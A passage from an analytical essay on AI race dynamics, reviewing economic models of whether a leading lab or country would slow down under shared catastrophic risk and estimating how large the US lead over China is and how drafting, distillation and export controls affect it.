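| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, willing to take risks | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano took fewer risks in front than at the back, but when the prompt told it to take risks, it took more in front. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human races, that players who often choose Unsafe end up in front. Position made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano. The description of the executive mattered far more than position. In the models tested for this, changing it from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

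It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Presenting the same game as a different story raised its share of Unsafe choices from zero to about a third. Larger models may do much better, but a model's choices can evidently depend on the wording as well as on the race.

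Neither experiment can show how a firm or a state would use a lead. A company deciding whether to delay a release has to consider investors, customers and regulators, and it can only guess at what its rivals are doing. The human participants made quick, anonymous decisions for a £2 prize, and the language models followed a prompt. None of them could pause, negotiate or use the time a lead provides for research that would make the next step safer.

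A setback also harms only the player who suffers it, and only a winner can suffer one. A player who is sure to lose therefore risks nothing by choosing Unsafe. A reckless rival can still hurt a careful player by taking the prize and lowering what that player earns in each round. If a laggard's failure would harm everyone, including the laggard, it would have something to lose by choosing Unsafe.

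## Would a leader slow down if disaster would hit everyone?

Even a selfish leader has a reason to slow down if a disaster would ruin it along with everyone else. In several models from 2025 and 2026, disaster is a shared hazard, meaning it harms all competitors whoever causes it. In some of these models, the leader stops at the limit of what is safe, but in others, rivals rush ahead even though each expects to be worse off as a result. The outcome depends largely on whether one competitor's restraint makes a disaster less likely.

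### Keeping pace with safety research

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Only when either firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle do both firms risk a disaster, which would end their profits forever. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is beyond that limit, so a leader controls it alone until the laggard catches up. During a pause, capabilities that are already too advanced stay dangerous until safety research reaches them.

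Suppose that each 0.01 increase in a firm's capability raises its own profit by about 2 percent and lowers its rival's by about 1 percent, and that g is 0.5. The units of time and capability are arbitrary. If two equally capable firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If they pace instead, moving at the speed of safety research, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and they face no risk. Both therefore do better by pacing if the hazard of racing is above 0.5.

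A firm loses more by slowing down if its rival races regardless. It gives up the full 2 percent of profit for each 0.01 of capability, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. Slowing to 0.5 then lowers its profit growth by 1, so it slows down only if the hazard is above 1. More generally, let a be the effect of a firm's capability on its own profit (2 here) and b the effect on its rival's (1 here). The firm slows to g only if the hazard is above (1 − g)(a − b) when the rival would slow down too, or above (1 − g)a when the rival races regardless.

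| Hazard of racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Level firms cannot keep pacing, because either would gain by racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above 1 | Pacing is stable, but always racing is not |

The same cut-offs apply to a hazard that grows with distance from the safe limit, once that hazard is converted into the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety research lowers the cut-offs, which would be 0.1 and 0.2 if g were 0.9.

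Between the cut-offs, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is equivalent to 0.9, and the leader is at the edge of safety with a lead of 0.1. The next table shows the value of the leader's future profits as a multiple of its initial rate of profit. The value of shared pacing is calculated from their formulas.

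| What happens | Value to leader |
|---|---|
| Leader races immediately | 0.345 |
| Leader paces, and both firms pace once they are level | 0.370 |
| Leader paces until the firms are level, but the laggard never stops racing | 0.340 |

A longer lead makes slowing down less attractive in this range. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that a leader at the edge of safety slows down if its lead is less than about 0.29 and races if its lead is longer. Slowing down is worthwhile only because both firms will pace once they are level, and a laggard that is further behind takes longer to catch up. If the hazard is above 1, the leader slows down however far ahead it is. A leader that has already gone far beyond the safe limit may race even then, because a pause would sacrifice a lot of growth and still leave it exposed for a long time.

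### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies often have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk.

Two level firms can still keep each other pacing if each paces as long as it has seen the other pace, and races forever once it sees the other race. But a firm that starts racing can do so for the whole lag, L, before its rival finds out, which puts it (1 − g)L ahead. It keeps that lead because both firms race from then on. A longer lag makes the lead larger, so racing first becomes more tempting.

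With the same numbers as before, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, pacing is stable up to these lags:

| Hazard of racing | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Independent evaluators inside each company, which Amodei wants, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. This part of the model assumes that the firms start level, so it doesn't give the longest lag a leader could accept. But a leader that lets its rival catch up is relying on shared pacing afterwards, and in the middle range that lasts only if each firm can soon see when the other breaks away.

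### Rushing at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger need not slow anyone down. Two equal competitors can each deploy a very powerful AI at a cost of I. It works safely with probability p and is then worth V to the first mover and nothing to the other. If it fails, it does harm H to each of them. The expected payoffs are:

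going first: pV − (1 − p)H − I

going second: −(1 − p)H

The expected harm is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/p, however large H is.

Suppose deployment costs 10, has an 80 percent chance of being safe and otherwise does 100 of harm to each competitor. Going first is better than going second if V, the gain from safely deploying first, is above 12.5, but the first mover expects to come out ahead only if V is above 37.5. If V is 25, the expected loss is 10 for going first and 20 for going second, so a competitor that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the suicide region. Doubling the harm raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, so greater danger widens the range in which both competitors rush despite expecting a loss.

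This comparison leaves out the case in which both wait and neither loses anything. If V were certain to stay at 25, a competitor that trusted its rival to wait would have no reason to accept a loss of 10. Waiting becomes fragile if both expect V to rise past 37.5. Each then expects a race at that point and has a reason to act slightly earlier. As each tries to act before the other, the race can start as early as when V reaches 12.5. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their players are deciding whether to start a race, whereas players already in one must assume that the rival is accelerating.

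### What equality hides

The competitors in Tan's model have the same costs, but the formulas also work if costs differ. A laggard whose costs are κ times the leader's prefers to go first only once V exceeds 12.5κ. If κ is at least 3, the leader can wait until it breaks even, at V = 37.5. If the harm doubles, κ has to be at least 5. The leader needs this larger cost advantage because greater harm makes it want to wait longer but doesn't change when the laggard would go first.

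A difference in safety changes the result more. If the leader's AI would be safe with probability 80 percent and the laggard's with probability 60 percent, letting the laggard go first would add 20 to the leader's expected harm. Tan calls this increase the saviour premium. It is larger than the cost of deployment, so the leader would rather go first than second even if V were zero. Tan sees this reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race. On this account, the competitors most worried about disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

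But the difference in safety also gives the laggard a reason to hold back, if the laggard accepts that it is less safe. Going first would raise its own expected harm from 20 to 40, so it prefers to go first only once V exceeds 50, compared with about 16.7 if both were 60 percent safe. The leader could therefore wait well past its own break-even point of 37.5, because the laggard would not yet want to go first. The rush returns if each believes that it is the safer one, since both then want to go first at any value of V.

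Tan treats safety as something that improves with time at the same rate for everyone, but suggests that competitors would end up with unequal risks if they could choose how much to invest in it. The saviour premium would then reflect real differences instead of self-flattering beliefs. Those differences would either hurry the leader or make the race less intense, depending on whether the less safe competitor could see and believe them.

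In this model, a lead in capability can also restore the option to wait if the leader can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. The leader can then ignore the laggard and wait until its own expected gain is positive. Tan warns that the same transparency could cause a rush near the end. A laggard that sees the leader about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in desperation, much like the gambling laggards in Stafford and colleagues' model. Sharing the prize reduces this pressure. If the second mover received 40 percent of V in the main example, neither competitor would prefer to go first until V reached 62.5, which is also the point where their combined expected gain would be zero.

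### What a month of delay must achieve

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before an AI lab will accept it. In this model, three equal labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. If any lab causes a disaster, all three lose everything they stood to gain. Otherwise, each lab has a business of its own, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier makes a lab more likely to win it.

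In the main calibration, finishing a month later costs a lab 2.75 percent of its expected payoff. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent and the smaller chance of the prize for 2.5 percent. The lab's delay makes all three labs safer, but the lab counts only its own third of that benefit. A month of delay therefore has to be three times as effective before one lab will choose it alone. It must be able to cut the industry's total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points if all the labs took it:

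| Source | Hazard reduction required for one month of delay |
|---|---|
| Discounting (later gains are worth less) | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality (harm to the other labs) | 0.5% |
| Contest (rivals become more likely to win the prize) | 7.5% |

If a common rule slowed all three labs equally, the required reduction would be only 0.25 percent, because one of them would still win the prize and the rule would account for the harm to all three. The next table shows the effect of removing each force separately. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula.

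| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other, so the share of the danger attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

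Gan takes the speed and danger of the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the strength of the contest for a prize to whatever makes labs devote half their computing power to research, without measuring how strongly real labs compete. The large figure for the contest is therefore whatever discounting and the hazard externality leave unexplained. It shows that those two forces could not explain such a fast race in this model, but it does not show that a prize explains how actual companies behave.

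The labs in the model are equal, but its payoffs also show how a head start would change the contest. The next table applies those payoffs to a lab that will finish before two evenly matched rivals.

| Head start at the finish | Chance of winning the prize | Gain from the contest if the lab finishes a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 55% | 2.1% |
| 2 years | 75% | 1.3% |
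| 3 years | 88% | 0.6% |
| 4 years | 95% | 0.3% |

A one-year lead barely weakens a lab's incentive to go faster, because the prize often goes to a later finisher and even a leader can improve its odds by speeding up. The contest matters less than discounting only once the lead reaches about four years. Making the contest more sensitive to timing would strengthen the incentive for evenly matched labs and weaken it for a clear leader. If it were twice as sensitive, a month would be worth 5 percent to evenly matched labs but only about 0.6 percent to a lab two years ahead.

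A lab can also slow down alone in the hope that others will follow. If one of Gan's labs adopts the common rule alone, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds everyone. After a small slowdown by one lab, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough compared with the labs' ordinary business, and speed up if it is smaller.

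More safety work makes speed less dangerous, so labs respond by going faster, which offsets part of the benefit. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent moves research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little slowdown from the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

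If each lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the common rule's pace without any agreement. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so no lab could gain time without adding to a danger that it fully shared. Immediate publication would restore the value of waiting by eliminating leads. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

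### More competitors

Several companies can share a country's lead, so the number of competitors matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. They find that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster once someone builds it.

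There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer firms, they expect to gain from it. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The logic is the same as in Tan's suicide region, but here it applies only above the critical number.

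More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, since firms use some of them for safety, but above that number they increase the danger. According to the article, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, in which rivals might speed up.

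Gan also finds that more labs make the race more dangerous, although each new lab brings its own computing power. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures assume that adding a lab would not change the total hazard if all labs kept the same research share. If each lab adds a fixed hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

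An earlier model reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of more players. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Competition is dangerous with only two players, but additional players make it less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable. If the model is right, a cautious leader cannot lower the danger just by caring less about winning.

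### The harm a leader does not bear

A leader may go too fast for society even if no rival can catch it. Suppose Gan's labs no longer had a prize to compete for. Because each lab would ignore the other labs' losses, it would still delay a month only if that cut the hazard by at least 0.75 percent. The common rule would require a cut of only 0.25 percent. The chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. If the danger at full speed were 25 percent, the chance would be about 10 percent instead of 4.

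If a single company owned the whole industry, this difference would disappear, because the company would bear every lab's losses. It would accept any month of delay that cut the hazard by at least 0.25 percent. But the common rule reflects only the labs' joint interest, and leaves out what customers gain from AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

Society could favor a delay that the company would reject, because society has more to lose in a catastrophe. With each month of delay, the company loses 0.25 percent of its profits and society loses 0.25 percent of the benefits of AI. In a catastrophe, the company loses all those profits, while society loses the benefits of AI and much of what it already has. If the existing things it would lose are worth nine times the benefits of AI, its total loss is ten times those benefits. Society would then accept a month of delay that cut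 the hazard by only 0.025 percent. If the delay would cut the hazard by between 0.025 and 0.25 percent, the company goes ahead although society would rather wait.

The company moves too fast because it bears a smaller share of the harm from speed than of the benefit. If everyone else stood to lose only their share of AI's benefits, the company's choice would match society's. A company that earned little from AI's benefits but would lose everything in a catastrophe might be too slow. The gap between the company's choice and society's therefore depends on what a catastrophe would destroy besides the gains from AI.

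Tan's model has a simple version of the same gap. In the main example, a leader with no rival breaks even when V reaches 37.5. The two competitors together break even only at 62.5, because a failure harms both of them. The model leaves out harm to people outside the race. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, with money set aside in advance. Delaying two equal rivals until V reaches 62.5 would require a penalty of 200, twice the harm to each. A leader without a rival already counts its own loss of 100, so a penalty of another 100 would be enough. Tan accepts that no company could set aside enough money to cover a global catastrophe.

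### How much danger is enough?

Even a leader that cares only about itself may slow down if the hazard is large enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, yet a leader at the edge of safety slows down if the hazard is above (1 − g)a, which is 1 in the example. If it also cared about harm to others, it would slow down at a lower hazard.

A firm with no rival would have the same cut-off of 1, because racing would add 1 to its profit growth. Two level firms would both gain from pacing at any hazard above 0.5, because when they race, each loses part of its gain to the other's progress. A firm without rivals keeps its whole gain, so at hazards between 0.5 and 1 it would race, while two level firms could agree to pace.

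Whether a leader would slow down depends on how much its restraint would lower the hazard, compared with what it would gain by advancing, and not on the size of the hazard alone. In Gan's calibration, if safety research produced no new knowledge over time, delay would only add months of exposure to danger, so neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. In Tan's comparison, restraint by one competitor does not lower the hazard at all, because the rival deploys instead, so the size of the disaster makes no difference. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's restraint can remove the danger completely, but only until the laggard catches up. After that, the laggard has to hold back too.

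## How large are the leads in AI, and how long would they last if the leader slowed?

The best Chinese AI models are about four to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on the tests and the date. The leading American companies are often only weeks apart. If the US slowed to half pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months against a rival that kept its speed. It would last 28 months if China also lost half a month of progress for each month the US gave up, which is plausible because Chinese labs learn so much from American models.

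### How far China is behind

From 2023 to December 2025, the best Chinese AI model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day, Epoch measures how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model of that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was four months at its shortest. When the data end, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

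Several newer estimates use other models or narrower tests. Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This gap is similar to the one it measured between countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight at the time. Two estimates cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Epoch's Alexander Barry made one in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute made the other, which NDTV reported. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated the lag of its own V4 model in a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations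 quotes.

| Estimate | Period or model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | From January 2026 | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek, its own model | V4, April 2026 | 3–6 |
| Tveit Ihle, public tests | Before June 2026 | 4–6 |
| Tveit Ihle, private tests | Before June 2026 | 8–10 |
| AI Security Institute, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 |
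| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 |

The AI Security Institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so China has been catching up on the institute's tests. Tveit Ihle's two rows differ because Chinese labs seem to train their models towards the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. His results on private tests suggest that the usual figures understate the American lead.

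ChinaTalk gives another reason to think so. Epoch dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this difference, which would make it about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, since outsiders cannot see when a company finishes a model it has not released.

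Most of these figures also measure how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. A leader that wants to slow down needs to know how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if progress is steady. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been four months behind the frontier on average, and eight points behind on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace a gain of eight points takes almost seven months. The lag in months looked short despite the large gap in points because the frontier had moved unusually fast just before these measurements.

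A percentage gap in test scores is even harder to convert into time. Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best American one, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Closing that gap could take weeks or most of a year, depending on how quickly scores on those tests are rising.

The measured lead also depends on when models are released. A measurement taken the week the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, in July 2026, would have found the lead close to its smallest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world at its release, but by September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests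 Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

In November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best Chinese model at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one at 65, and suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. Part of the gap in scores comes from a recent change to Artificial Analysis's tests that hurt Chinese models.

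### Why companies are closer than countries

By Epoch's count, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after its previous model and one week after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 broke a three-way tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the Artificial Analysis index, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*.

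America's lead over China is the lead of whichever American company is ahead at the time, so it doesn't change when one American company overtakes another. It can be long and stable even when no single company has a long or stable lead. American companies also have similar access to chips, money and researchers. Chinese companies have far fewer chips, and a new model release doesn't remove that disadvantage.

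Seven weeks may even overstate the gap between the companies. If two equally capable companies each released a model every 14 weeks, with their releases staggered by seven weeks, the top place would change hands every seven weeks although neither company was more capable. Much of a company's measured lead may therefore reflect how recently it released a model.

By the basic formula for a head start, a company that was truly seven weeks ahead and slowed to half pace would lose its lead in 14 weeks. A country seven months ahead would keep its lead for 14 months, but only if all its leading companies slowed together. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the gap between Chinese companies as much narrower than the gap between China and the United States, so no single Chinese company could promise restraint on behalf of the rest.

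### What China gains by following

The basic formula assumes that the laggard keeps its pace whatever the leader does. This is doubtful for China because of drafting, the progress that comes from following the leader. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate distillation, the largest part of drafting.

According to IFP, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that difference should put China about 13 months behind. The measured gap is only about half as long, so something must be helping China catch up. IFP estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk, which reports the estimate, describes the evidence behind it as useful but scarce.

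Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. The 6.5 months from distillation therefore correspond to two doublings, or four times the computing power. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which likens the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Distillation works well because it replaces much of the expensive work of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from the ones that work. American labs now spend more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning. A lab that distils the finished model gets the successful solutions without having to run the failed attempts. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test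 rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

DeepSeek's experiment shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps a lab that is already near the frontier. Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only so much and doesn't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese labs have also published their own innovations. ChinaTalk argues that IFP's figure of 6.5 months understates the total benefit of drafting, because followers gain in other ways too. For example, a lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments for much less than the leader paid.

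It is also uncertain how long a lead an advantage in computing power gives. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, while IFP's numbers imply about 11 months. The AI Futures Project expects a fivefold American advantage to keep China only three to six months behind, partly because each country divides its chips among many companies and uses. If computing power matters less than IFP assumes, drafting must also explain less of China's progress.

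### A lead that shrinks more slowly

Suppose both countries would normally make one month of progress per month. If the US slows to a fraction s of that pace, it gives up 1 − s months of progress every month. Let φ be the share of this loss that China suffers too because it has less to copy. China then moves at 1 − φ(1 − s), so the gap closes by (1 − s)(1 − φ) each month, and a lead of L months lasts

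L/((1 − s)(1 − φ)) months.

If the US had a seven-month lead and slowed to half pace, and φ were 0.5, the lead would last 7/(0.5 × 0.5), or 28 months. In that time the US would make 14 months of progress instead of 28. The next table shows how much the result depends on φ.

| φ | US stops | US at half pace | US at 75% pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 19 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
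| 0.75 | 28 | 56 | 112 |

IFP's estimate gives some support for a φ of 0.5. Suppose drafting always recovers half the distance between the American frontier and the point China would reach unaided with its own computing power. If the US gives up a month of progress, the frontier is a month closer to that point, and China gets half a month less from drafting. But drafting might instead be worth a fixed number of months, however fast the US moves. In that case φ is zero, and the lead lasts only 14 months at half pace. The gain from drafting can't stay fixed until the lead runs out, because a lab cannot overtake a model by copying it, but it might stay fixed for a while.

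China's slowdown would probably also come later than the US one, because Chinese labs would still have several months of American progress left to match. If they kept their full speed for the first six months and then slowed by half as much as the US did, the lead would last 22 months instead of 28.

φ could also be below zero. If American labs had to use fewer chips, some of the chips they would have bought might go to Chinese labs, directly or through data centres abroad. At present, chips that don't go to China are sold elsewhere, mostly to American companies, which can't get enough of them. A limit on those companies' use of chips would weaken that demand, so export controls would matter more during a slowdown than before it.

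China seems less likely to speed up for other reasons. Qian doubts that its researchers, electricity or data could close the gap during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but power can't replace advanced chips. Chinese labs train on much the same text as American labs, most of it from the Western internet. These arguments suggest that φ is unlikely to be far below zero, but they don't show that it is as high as 0.5.

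### Limiting what the labs can use

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined two ways the US might slow down. In the first, the government limits what AI companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A lab that gives up half its chips would therefore lose much less than half its lead.

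The table uses IFP's figures to convert this into months. It assumes that American computing power falls to a fixed share of what it would have been and then grows at its usual rate. The last two columns show the lead under the two views of drafting.

| Computing power kept | US advantage | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting is worth up to 6.5 months |
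|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16× | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8× | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4× | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| An eighth | 2× | 3.3 months | 1.6 months | None |

If the US gave up half of its computing power, its lead would shrink by 1.6 months on the first view and 3.3 months on the second. Either way, this would be a one-time loss, because the gap stops shrinking once both countries' computing power grows at the same rate again. If US computing power were instead held under a fixed ceiling, Chinese computing power would keep growing towards that ceiling, and the lead would keep shrinking for as long as the ceiling stayed in place.

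The table leaves out the effect of computing power on research itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find better training methods, and that this effect will grow as AI does more of the research. If so, giving up chips also slows the discovery of new methods, and the lost progress would build up over time. A ban on using AI to automate research would have a similar effect, since it directly limits the rate of progress. If China's labs kept automating their own research, the basic formula would describe the result better than the table does.

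Most safety rules that lawmakers have proposed would shorten the lead far less than this. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that the leading American bills would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands might add another 1 percent. Together, these increases would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, the US would lose three to six days of it. The estimate covers rules about testing and disclosure, so it is of little use for judging limits strict enough to slow progress.

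### Holding models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model, to test it for safety. If drafting gains China about six months and American labs hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably survive and might even grow. American companies would earn less, but the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

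If the US delayed its releases, its lead would look smaller than it was to anyone who compared only released models. If Chinese models are seven months behind today's public American models, an extra six-month delay would reduce that gap to about one month, at least until Chinese labs ran short of models to copy. The lead inside the companies would be as large as before, but governments might demand an end to the delay because they believed the lead had almost vanished.

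Delaying releases also achieves only some of the goals of pacing. It gives testers time before the public can use a model, and gives everyone else time to prepare. But the companies would still be building and using more capable models internally, so the gap between capabilities and safety research would keep growing, and an accident inside a company could happen just as soon.

Delaying a release also cannot keep a model entirely out of reach. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for only about forty chosen partners. Members of a small private group gained access to it the same day, reportedly with a contractor's credentials. Even during a delay, competitors could still learn from the leader in other ways, such as hiring, espionage and conversations between researchers.

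### Ways to widen the lead

Export controls and measures against distillation both aim to lengthen the American lead, and Anthropic claims that together they could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from both policies. The lower figure is close to IFP's estimate of the lead if China couldn't distil at all. On IFP's numbers, the American advantage in computing power would have to grow from 16-fold to about 170-fold for the lead to reach 24 months. On the conversion in Astral Codex Ten, 24 months looks much easier to reach.

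There is good evidence that the controls raise China's costs. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without sanctions. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will probably produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the US in 2026, according to an IFP estimate that Feith cites for the Hudson Institute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes the controls as a burden but not an absolute barrier. The controls hold back the whole industry more than any single model, since a company with few chips can still concentrate them on one large training run.

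Chinese companies have also found ways around the export controls. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Some of these chips are bought legally and some are smuggled, but the largest source is renting, mostly from data centres in Southeast Asia. In 2025, four Chinese engineers carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

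Stricter enforcement seems to work. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require permits for exporting AI chips. By November 2026, the US had also tightened its rules on renting. Data centres in the region then had spare capacity, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. This evidence is still early, and delayed releases do not show that the lead has changed.

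Measures against distillation have greatly reduced the data that Chinese firms collect. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. According to Anthropic's early figures, the data harvested from its models fell by 90 to 99 percent, though the measures may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. The rate at which OpenAI's own testers could recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

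It is much less clear how far this slows Chinese models. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their users' conversations as training data. A model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, its actions remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a lab can check the code by running it. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

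The two policies would also affect a slowdown differently. Suppose again that drafting closes half the gap between the US frontier and where China would be on its computing power alone. If the US ended all drafting, its lead would eventually double from seven months to 14. But φ would fall from 0.5 to zero, because China would no longer depend on American progress. If the US then slowed to half pace, its lead would last 14/0.5 = 28 months, the same as before.

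On this assumption, China's own computing power sets the date on which it would overtake a slower US, so ending drafting doesn't postpone that date, but it keeps China further behind until then. If the US wanted to speed up again while it was still two months ahead, it could run at half pace for 24 months without drafting and for 20 with it. The larger lead also takes time to appear, so the US would have less than 28 months if it ended drafting and slowed down on the same day.

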